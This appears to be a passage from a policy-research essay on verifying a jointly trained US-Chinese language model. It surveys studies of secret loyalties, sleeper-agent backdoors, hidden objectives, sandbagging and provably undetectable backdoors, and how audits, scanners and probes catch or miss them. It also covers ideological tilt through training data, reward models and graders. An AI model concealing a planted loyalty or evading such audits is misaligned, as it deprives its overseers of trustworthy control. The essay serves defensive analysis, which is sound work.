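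One reader of the draft also objected that exact replay requires every library and data loader to be repeatable at the same time, and that freezing them all would slow honest work so much that people would move it to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that running a finished model is usually repeatable already. The reader agreed but maintained the objection for training. Open-1B and CertiSum answer part of that remaining objection, though they make training slower.

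The same critic was more worried about false alarms. Cankaya would have AI inspectors judge whether a calculation served a forbidden purpose, and they will sometimes be wrong. After enough mistakes, B's officials might dismiss warnings, and a careful cheat could hide among the errors. Exact hash comparisons should give A and B far fewer false alarms, perhaps a handful in a run if their rate of faulty chips matches ByteDance's. Cankaya says the two sides need to agree on a procedure for tracing each mismatch to a fault or to malice, but the draft does not yet contain one.

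## Can an audit of the finished weights find a hidden backdoor?

Replay can't reveal a backdoor that came from the agreed data, so auditing the finished weights is the last chance to catch one before either government uses the model. Auditors have found many planted backdoors, mostly ones that react to a fixed phrase. They are much worse at finding narrow loyalties, and no existing audit can show that a large model has nothing hidden in it. Banerjee and Aarne list model audits among four defences against subversion and consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

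Ordinary testing finds very little, because a good backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes 75 models trained to give a set response to a trigger. When each was given 1,000 prompts without the trigger, 59 never gave the response, and none gave it more than five times. Auditors therefore need methods that draw the behaviour out or look for it inside the network.

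### Questioning a loyal model

Lamerton and Roger tried this on their three loyal Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters), which acted for one politician in about 70 per cent of matching conversations. The auditors used five methods:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and letting it continue
- doing the same in a scratchpad that the model might treat as private
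- removing the chat format and having it continue raw text
- letting it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own

The researchers repeated each method with auditors who knew different amounts about the loyalty. The table shows how often answers to direct questions revealed it, out of 30 answers per model. The last column covers three 7-billion-parameter models for which the researchers diluted the poison to between 3.125 and 12.5 per cent of the training data.

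| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Diluted poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| When the loyalty activates | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who benefits | 10% | 17% | 10% | 0 to 3% |
| Both of these | 7% | 13% | 33% | 0% |

The other four methods also found nothing unless the auditor knew the beneficiary. Across all the trained models, that makes 3,150 answers without a detection. Auditors who knew when the loyalty activated did no better than those who knew almost nothing. Each figure is based on only 30 answers, so small differences mean little (the fall from 17 to 13 per cent is one answer), but the absence of detections was consistent.

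An automated audit did no better. Petri is a program in which one AI holds long conversations with another and scores them for worrying behaviour. Its scores for the loyal models were close to those for the original Qwen models unless it was given both the beneficiary and the activating condition. Even then, human reviewers saw loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main models, but also in 70 per cent of those with the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to be loyal. An extreme enough prompt can apparently make a small model look loyal without that training.

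### How much it helps to have a suspect

A and B would each look first for a loyalty to the other's government, which gives them the piece of knowledge that mattered most in the experiment. A 10 per cent success rate may also be better than it looks, because B can question the model as often as it likes. If the tries are independent, 30 of them give a 96 per cent chance of at least one true confession.

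A real confession is hard to recognise because models under this kind of questioning often invent secret objectives to fit the question. Lamerton and Roger's AI judge had a full description of what to look for, yet human reviewers agreed on only 71 of the 106 answers it flagged as revealing the loyalty. B would have no such description. A thousand answers might include a hundred real confessions and many false ones, and B would have no obvious way to separate them.

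B could ask the same questions about other leaders and compare the answers. In a test of this on the 7-billion-parameter model, 18 per cent of answers showed loyalty to the true beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent to each of four other people. But those auditors knew the activating condition as well as the name. When Petri was given only the name, it found no meaningful difference.

So B would have to guess the condition too. With 10 suspects, 1,000 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, B would need 200,000 conversations. A government could probably afford that, although Lamerton and Roger call a search like this prohibitively expensive. Thinking of the right condition seems harder, since A can choose something obscure.

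A could also choose a less obvious beneficiary, such as one ministry or a company. Its poison would presumably be diluted, as it would be in almost any joint dataset. When the auditor knew the beneficiary, direct questions to models trained on diluted poison succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. Having a suspect helps B, but it isn't enough to justify approving the model based on questioning.

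### Reading the data instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. An AI monitor rated 100 random conversations from each diluted mix for how concerning they were. When 12.5 per cent of the mix was poison, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent it was three of five, and at 3.125 per cent it was one of three.

Those proportions are very large for a pre-training dataset. Even the lowest would mean that more than 300 million of A and B's 10 billion documents were poisoned.

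To find 250 poisoned documents, the monitor would have to read every document. It gave its highest rating to two clean conversations in each sample, or about 2 per cent. At that rate, it would raise 200 million false alarms across 10 billion documents. A and B could discard all of those documents unread. But the monitor gave its highest rating to only nine of the roughly 22 poisoned conversations that the three samples should have contained. The poison was also easy to recognise, because it openly encouraged political violence.

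### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and other teams try to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data, as A and B would. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, direct questioning failed completely under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, a tool for examining a network's internals, could recover the objective.

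In a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors who could only query the models could not reliably identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human teams are scarce, and they can play each auditing game only once. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them further not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator talked to each model, used one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

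With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator included the right answer among its guesses 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as raw text, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the network's internals did less well. One of them altered the models' internal calculations to push them towards honesty, and the models then reported faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

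Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The hardest models to audit had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had then been penalised for confessing in a further stage of training. On these, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A capable saboteur would want the same protection, but in a joint run this would require extra training examples, and each one would give B another chance to notice.

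One of the behaviours resembles a narrow loyalty. The model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it and treated other people normally. The investigator rarely found this by talking to the model, and none of the internal tools helped. But when a tool had the model write the user's side of many conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A simpler form of this method found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's models unless the auditor named the beneficiary, so B shouldn't rely on this method.

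These success rates probably overstate the auditor's ability in one respect. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, and the investigator could get nine of its ten guesses wrong and still succeed, so the figures don't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a clean model. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a weak investigator by current standards.

### Looking inside the network

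As a network reads text, each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that auditors train to recognise something from these numbers, such as whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, given one case of imminent misbehaviour and one normal case from deliberately backdoored models, probes could tell which was which more than 99 per cent of the time. Some of these probes had learned only from general examples that did not include the backdoor's trigger.

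But a probe can detect misbehaviour only when the model's input contains the trigger. If B's auditors never supply it, the probe will detect nothing, so probes are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving it beforehand. They can also miss a trigger that is present. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers used pre-training to plant a Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. After the phrase, language probes still indicate English through the middle and later layers.

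A broader approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active "features" out of thousands, many of which people can interpret. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), such features almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without one. However, switching off the features that responded to the trigger often failed to stop the triggered behaviour. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which B couldn't do.

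The audit tool needs checking as well. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attacker who can't modify the language model and alters only an autoencoder inserted at one layer. A and B should therefore each train their own autoencoder.

They can also compare checkpoints. Sheshadri and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and inferred the subject of the training much better than agents that only questioned the model. A and B have every checkpoint, so they could do this for each stage of post-training. Poison scattered through pre-training would be harder to find this way, because every segment contains about 2 million other documents that change the same weights.

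### Scanners that search for the trigger

Several programs from 2026 try to recover the trigger itself. This is useful in practice because B can test a suspected trigger by typing it in, and A can repeat the test.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise unusual training text. The scanner makes the model produce fragments of text, looks for recurring strings and tests which of them change the model's output and internal attention in a suspicious way. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response to a trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms. The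 scanner may also miss triggers that vary with context.

B may not need the exact trigger phrase to find a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that in two models with about 7 billion parameters, words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. They take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, which those prompts don't trigger. They then run both models on a much wider range of prompts and look for those where the activations differ most. Prompts close in meaning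 to the trigger also tend to stand out, so auditors can use them to narrow the search for it.

One test model quoted Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The difference on its trigger prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses. A subtler model, which is closer to one with a narrow loyalty, favoured redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. Its signal was much weaker, at 7.0 standard deviations for trigger prompts and 3.7 for near misses.

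The researchers also had an attacker train a suspect model to resemble the clean one, and report that this couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. However, they had added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers to the test set by hand. The method also assumes that the hidden behaviour doesn't appear in response to ordinary prompts. If a loyalty slightly affected most of the model's answers, the copy would learn it too, and the difference between the two would disappear.

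*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for a backdoor without running the suspect model. The scanner calculates a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. It ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. When an attacker trained models to evade the scanner, the overall ranking no longer put the trigger first, although traces remained in individual parts of the network.

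If the backdoor in A and B's model reacts to a fixed phrase, B would have a fair chance of finding it with tools like these, though all the tests used much smaller models. But a secret loyalty may not depend on a fixed phrase.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools won't necessarily solve this. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold, there are backdoors that no test can detect in a reasonable time.

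Their first construction works on any model, but only against auditors who can't look inside. It uses a digital signature, which is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone can check. The saboteur adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and takes over the output if the signature is valid. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Somebody who examined the network might still notice the checker.

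The second construction is the one that tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and it withstands auditors who have all the weights and data. It applies to a simple type of classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

Here x is the input, written as a list of numbers, and g₁·x means multiplying the lists g₁ and x term by term and adding the results. The trainer draws the g's and b's at random and never changes them, so training sets only the w's.

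A saboteur picks a secret list of numbers, k. He then draws the model's weight lists, g, so that they look random but each g·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input shifts the angle inside each cosine by about half a circle. This reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the model's answer, so a refused loan would be approved. An auditor trying to distinguish these weights from ones drawn honestly would have to solve a problem at least as hard as the lattice problems on which much of the newest encryption depends.

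A language model is different because training changes all of its weights, including the ones that began as random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive this training.

Others have extended the result since then, each with its own restrictions:

- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover language models. They assume that even an honest developer scrambles the finished network with a cryptographic technique that hides how it works. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.
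- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover many deep networks, and even unlimited computing power would barely help the auditor. The first layer has to be random and stay fixed during training. The backdoor gives less control, since it only makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.
- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, edit the finished weights of ordinary image classifiers and hide the edit under random noise. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time.
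- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to other modern classifiers, but conjectures full undetectability without proving it.

### Does the theorem apply to a joint run?

None of these constructions works if A and B drew the seed together and replayed the whole run with matching hashes. The construction that uses fixed random layers works only if a saboteur chooses the random numbers, and commit and reveal prevents that as long as one side is honest. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend much the same defence: verified training with random numbers that no single party controls.

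Choudhary and colleagues assume that the victim sees only the delivered weights. They prove that an edited model looks like a clean model with noise added, but B would have the exact clean weights from its own replay, and any edit would change the hash. This is another reason to insist on bitwise reproducible training, since an edit disguised as noise might pass if B accepted an approximate match. A and B both own the weights and have no reason to agree to scramble the finished network. A signature checker in the architecture or code would have to get past B's reviewers.

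So the theorem doesn't show that A could hide an undetectable backdoor in a properly run joint project, or that B could find a hidden one. A still proposes half of the documents, and none of these papers settles whether poisoned data alone could produce an undetectable backdoor in a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that it couldn't, because earlier work on classifiers found that poisoned examples leave statistical traces. But Lamerton and Roger's auditors missed loyalties that came entirely from training data and had no cryptographic protection. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that verified training helps much less when the other party supplies the expertise as well as the computing power.

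### Removing a backdoor without finding it

B may not need to find a backdoor if it can disable any that exist. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 7 and 5 safely, the user picks a random number, say 30, and has the program compute 7 + 30 = 37 and 5 − 30 = 75, then 37 + 75 = 12. The program never receives 7 + 5, so an error planted on that sum has no effect. All three steps are correct about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

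They prove that similar methods remove backdoors from models of certain simple functions, including linear functions and polynomials. These methods rebuild the answer to one question from the answers to random others, and nobody knows how to do that for a request to summarise an intelligence report. A rough equivalent would be to have a trusted model paraphrase every prompt. That might destroy a trigger phrase, but a loyalty that responds to the meaning of the prompt would survive.

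The obvious alternative is more training, which has had mixed results. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoors in some set-ups but not others. The 2022 paper proves that a saboteur who controls the architecture and weights can rebuild any network so that further training by the usual method doesn't change it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a specialised method that disturbs the model's activations during training. The method improved backdoor removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

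B could also try to catch the trigger when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that this is possible for classes of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, but impossible, under cryptographic assumptions, for general programs of moderate size. Large neural networks can imitate such programs, so B has no theoretical guarantee of catching the trigger.

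Any extra training changes the weights, and therefore the hash. A and B would have to agree on the procedure, commit to its data and seed, and replay it like the rest of the run. A might object that B was using the clean-up to plant something of its own. B could clean up its own copy without asking, but the two governments would then be running different models, and they had agreed to a joint run to avoid that.

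## How could one side tilt the model's values?

A tilt shows up in the model's ordinary answers, without the trigger that a backdoor needs. The model might describe one government's courts a little more kindly, or recommend one country's suppliers a little more often, no matter who is asking. This can happen without anyone intending it. Even a perfect replay of the training run would not expose the tilt, because it comes from inputs that both sides approved. The same is true of poisoned data that passed both sides' screening.

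Banerjee and Aarne call systematic ideological bias the least concerning form of subversion, but they say it could do real harm if every government employee relied on a model that subtly shaped policy discussions and intelligence assessments. A and B plan to use their model roughly this widely in government, and for similar work.

### What the model reads

The languages and sources in the pre-training data can tilt a model's values before anyone writes a rule for it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn mostly from the web, with two collections of news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with the state's texts, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents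 that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

Researchers tested how extra training on Chinese documents changed the answers of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model with little Chinese in its original data. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same subjects and random Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

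If a billion of A and B's 10 billion documents were in Chinese, 16 million would match state media at the CulturaX rate, without anyone secretly adding them. That number is only loosely comparable to the 6,400 articles, because Llama was trained on those in a concentrated batch after its main training, but it is 64,000 times the 250 documents used for a simple backdoor.

A could ask to exclude the websites of B's government and newspapers, but this would miss most of the material because other sites copy it. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Matching passages against an archive of state media would catch more. B might then ask for an equivalent filter on American text, but it is unclear what that would be, since there is no central script to match against.

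A tilt can also go against the wishes of the developer's own government. China requires its companies' models to embody socialist values, but Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered two surveys of moral values more like Americans than like Chinese people. One survey asks whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, the models' answers to it scored 0.30 higher when compared with Americans' answers than with Chinese people's. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. The study doesn't establish the cause, but the large amount of English text in most training data is an obvious possible cause.

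### Who compares the answers

Post-training offers a more direct route. Raters pick whichever of two answers they prefer, and the developer trains the reward model on these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of answers X and Y,

probability that X wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(X) − r(Y)))).

Turned round, this gives the difference in scores from the share p of comparisons that X wins:

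r(X) − r(Y) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose X and Y are two answers to a question about a disputed island. A's raters prefer X 90 per cent of the time, and B's raters prefer it 10 per cent of the time. If each side supplies half of the labels, X wins half the comparisons and the reward gap is zero. If A supplies 60 per cent, X wins 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58 per cent, and the gap is ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32.

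That seems modest, but the next stage magnifies it. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which compares the old and new probabilities of each answer. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard solution, which for two answers comes to

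new odds of X = old odds × exp(reward gap / penalty).

If the odds start even and the penalty is 0.1, the odds become exp(0.32/0.1), or about 25 to 1, so the model chooses X about 96 per cent of the time.

| A's share of labels | X wins | Reward gap | Trained model chooses X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 51% | 50.8% | 0.03 | 58% |
| 55% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |

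Real training usually stops short of this ideal solution, and a reward model learns from many questions at once, so the figures are only a guide. But they show that setting the penalty is a political choice as well as a technical one. With a penalty of 1, the same labels would leave the model choosing X 58 per cent of the time, as often as the raters did. Someone who lowered the penalty for good engineering reasons could make the model almost always choose an answer that only a slight majority of raters preferred.

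The model's starting odds also matter. If pre-training has left the model choosing X 80 per cent of the time, perfectly balanced labels give a reward gap of zero, and the model still chooses X 80 per cent of the time.

A could also tilt the model's values through the choice of questions, even if the raters are honest and each side supplies the same number. If the dataset has 10,000 comparisons that reward frankness about B's prisons and none about A's, the model may learn to be frank about B's prisons and stay vague about A's. Or A could write both answers to a question so that they share an assumption in its favour, which the raters couldn't reject because they can only choose between the two. B would have to review the questions and the candidate answers as carefully as the labels.

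### The reward model's own preferences

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on raters' comparisons of answers, and Christian and colleagues found that the reward model keeps some of the original model's preferences. They had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". The same developer had used the same comparisons to train another on Meta's Llama, and that one scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

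Across ten leading reward models and 54 prompts, the models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships relatively high. The same difference appeared in the original pre-trained models, before any rater was involved.

More comparisons reduced the gap but did not reliably remove it. In the team's experiments with models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, it took about 100,000 comparisons to bring Llama and Gemma close together. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point. Another team's pair of reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although its training method may have helped preserve the original preferences.

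One-word answers are a crude test, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is weak evidence of how a model would treat foreign policy. But A and B would have to build their reward model on an existing model. If they choose an American or a Chinese one, one side may start with an advantage. If they use their own jointly pre-trained model, the reward model may inherit the tilt they want it to correct.

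### Clauses that a grader has to interpret

Developers also use AI graders, which read the model specification and judge whether an answer complies with it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or leave gaps, annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion in ranking answers. Both governments' lawyers could approve a clause such as "respect every country's territorial integrity", and the grader would still have to decide which country the disputed island belongs to.

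In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured how much graders disagree. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, and collected answers from twelve models. Three graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then checked OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification. Any two of them agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the specification's wording.

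All three graders came from American companies and were interpreting a document that an American company wrote in English. A Chinese and an American grader working from a translated compromise text might well disagree more. The grader's choices then have the same effect as raters' labels. If its interpretation of one clause makes X win 58 per cent of comparisons, the reward gap is again 0.32.

### Measured differences between American and Chinese models

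Published tests show political differences between the two countries' models, though their size depends heavily on the method. The US government's evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1.

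A later test, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), used more questions, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The published findings in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) cover a newer DeepSeek model's ability and cost but include no such score.

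In the most recent broad comparison, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked current models hundreds of free-response questions in five languages. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that a US company was using it generally reduced its pro-China lean. Some Chinese models openly criticised the Chinese government. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the evidence.

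The language effect also appears outside China. An audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, described by the politics site Good Authority, covered 38 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less open a country's media, the more the model's answers in that country's language favoured those in power, compared with its answers in English.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and scored DeepSeek's chat model 5 out of 10 in Chinese but 1 out of 10 in English. The paper suggests that developers deliberately aimed Beijing's message at foreigners, which is possible, but ten questions are weak evidence for that.

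Counting refusals would miss much of the difference. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely did and instead often endorsed official positions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that four models all recognised the same sensitive content but each responded to it differently. Refusals can also suggest a bias that isn't there. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of requests involving claims critical of China but only 70 per cent involving ordinary political claims, so its refusals reflected caution about politics in general.

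These results seem to conflict with Haslett and colleagues' finding that Chinese models answer like Americans. The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. A model can have fairly American views on divorce and still repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan. The format may also matter, since Haslett and colleagues made the models answer with a single number. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models reasoned more about which answer was expected.

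### Is a tilt easy to find?

Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological bias "relatively straightforward to detect", because it appears consistently and evaluators only have to keep asking about politically sensitive subjects. But Donaghy and colleagues, who built Open-1B, write that some preference biases are difficult or even impossible to detect until somebody analyses the particular domain.

Each view seems right about part of the problem. Once B has thought of a subject, it can easily test whether the model is tilted on it. B needs about 300 answers for an 80 per cent chance of telling a model that chooses X 58 per cent of the time from an even-handed one, with the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If the model chooses X 52 per cent of the time, B needs about 5,000. A government could afford to collect that many answers on each of 10,000 subjects. About 500 of the subjects would look tilted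 by chance, but B could test those again.

Choosing which subjects to test is harder. The think tank CEIAS describes a study that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism, where few political evaluators would have looked. CEPA, another think tank, describes an Estonian report on the war in Ukraine in which DeepSeek, when asked about the atrocities in Bucha, added without prompting that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

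Military advice is a more serious example. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested models on more than 400 international crises and found DeepSeek significantly more hawkish than OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Google's Gemini and Meta's small Llama model were about as hawkish as DeepSeek, so the tilt didn't follow the developer's nationality. An evaluator who tested only for loyalty to Beijing or Washington would have missed it.

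Banerjee and Aarne caution that detection becomes much harder if a model can scheme and conceal its aims from evaluators. They are also confident only about finding a bias, not about removing it. Developers can suppress obvious bias in post-training, but subtler patterns often persist, and tracing a bias to particular documents among trillions of tokens is difficult.

Any test for tilt also depends on what counts as untilted. The sample-size calculation assumes that an even-handed model chooses X half the time in the island dispute, but A's government would say that a fair model chooses X every time. Existing benchmarks build in similar assumptions. Ozerov says he judges praise of China's government from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. To get full marks on the Taiwan benchmark, a model must give answers that Beijing rejects. B would hardly accept the American government's test as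 neutral, because it counts Chinese narratives but not American ones, and its announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

Balance can't settle every question either. Whether soldiers killed protesters near Tiananmen Square in 1989 is a question of fact, and a model that gives equal weight to a denial is wrong rather than neutral. The Jarvis AI report *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes a German benchmark on which models from three Chinese companies gave balanced answers on between 17 and 41 per cent of 967 sensitive topics. The benchmark indicates how often the models evade or repeat doctrine, but somebody had to decide what counted as balanced.

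### Quotas and bargaining

Equal label quotas are the simplest remedy for a lopsided reward model, but they have to be very exact. Suppose each side supplies 50,000 labels and a quality check discards 2,000 of B's. A's share rises to 51 per cent, and in the idealised calculation the model chooses X 58 per cent of the time.

Quotas also reward exaggeration. If each side supplies half the labels and A tells its raters to favour X more heavily, they might choose it 99 per cent of the time instead of 90. If B's raters still choose X 10 per cent of the time, X wins 54.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the trained model chooses it about 86 per cent of the time. B would soon notice and tell its own raters to exaggerate too, and the labels would then carry little information about what the raters think.

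Alternatively, each side could train its own reward model, and a fixed rule could combine the scores. Suppose A's reward model scores answer X at 2.2 and answer Y at 0, while B's scores X at 0 and Y at 2.2. A third answer, Z, sets out both governments' positions and the evidence, and gets 1 from each. Averaging the scores gives X and Y 1.1 each and Z only 1, so the compromise loses. If the rule multiplies the scores instead, X and Y get 0 and Z gets 1, so the compromise wins. Multiplying is a simple version of the bargaining rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It also weakens the incentive to exaggerate, because doubling all of A's scores doesn't change which answer wins.

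A could still lie about particular answers, for example by training its reward model to score Z at zero. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as zero, since comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The natural choice is the outcome if they fail to agree, such as a refusal to answer, but that favours whichever government minds a refusal less. Each reward model would still inherit preferences from its base model. Letting each side choose its own base model makes a one-sided tilt less likely, but wouldn't remove a tilt that both base models share.

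### Writing the rules together

A jointly written specification can do more than quotas if it comes with test cases. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest looking for bad clauses where models disagree. On requests where five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five broke OpenAI's specification 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent where they mostly agreed. Many of those failures pointed to contradictions or ambiguities in the text.

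Before training, A and B could run both sides' graders over 10,000 test cases, and rewrite a clause or add an example wherever the graders differed. If the graders agreed 70 per cent of the time, 3,000 cases would be left to settle. Diplomats could shorten the work by grouping these cases, since many would involve disagreements over the same few words.

Rivals often reach agreement by being vague. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States said it "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, a word that let both governments sign without agreeing. A model that answers millions of questions can't stay that vague, and its answers gradually settle points the diplomats left open. Even a precise specification covers only the cases its writers thought of. Agreement between the graders is also weak evidence of fairness if both learned from much the same web text.

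Public input could make the result more legitimate than a bargain between officials. A and B might ask random samples of citizens to compare answers or comment on draft clauses, but they would first have to decide how to weight the responses. One vote per person would give China about 80 per cent of the weight, and one vote per country would give it half. People in other countries, who might also use the model, would have no vote under either rule.

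Surveys may also be least useful on the subjects that matter most. Haslett and colleagues had to leave out parts of the World Values Survey because the Chinese data lacked answers on topics such as security and political regimes. Even when people answer, there may be no national view to represent. In the other survey they used, Chinese participants' answers were on average slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese participants.

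### One base model, two national versions

The two national versions that Goldstein and Salib propose would avoid much of this bargaining, because A would no longer need B's consent to how A's version answers a question about the island.

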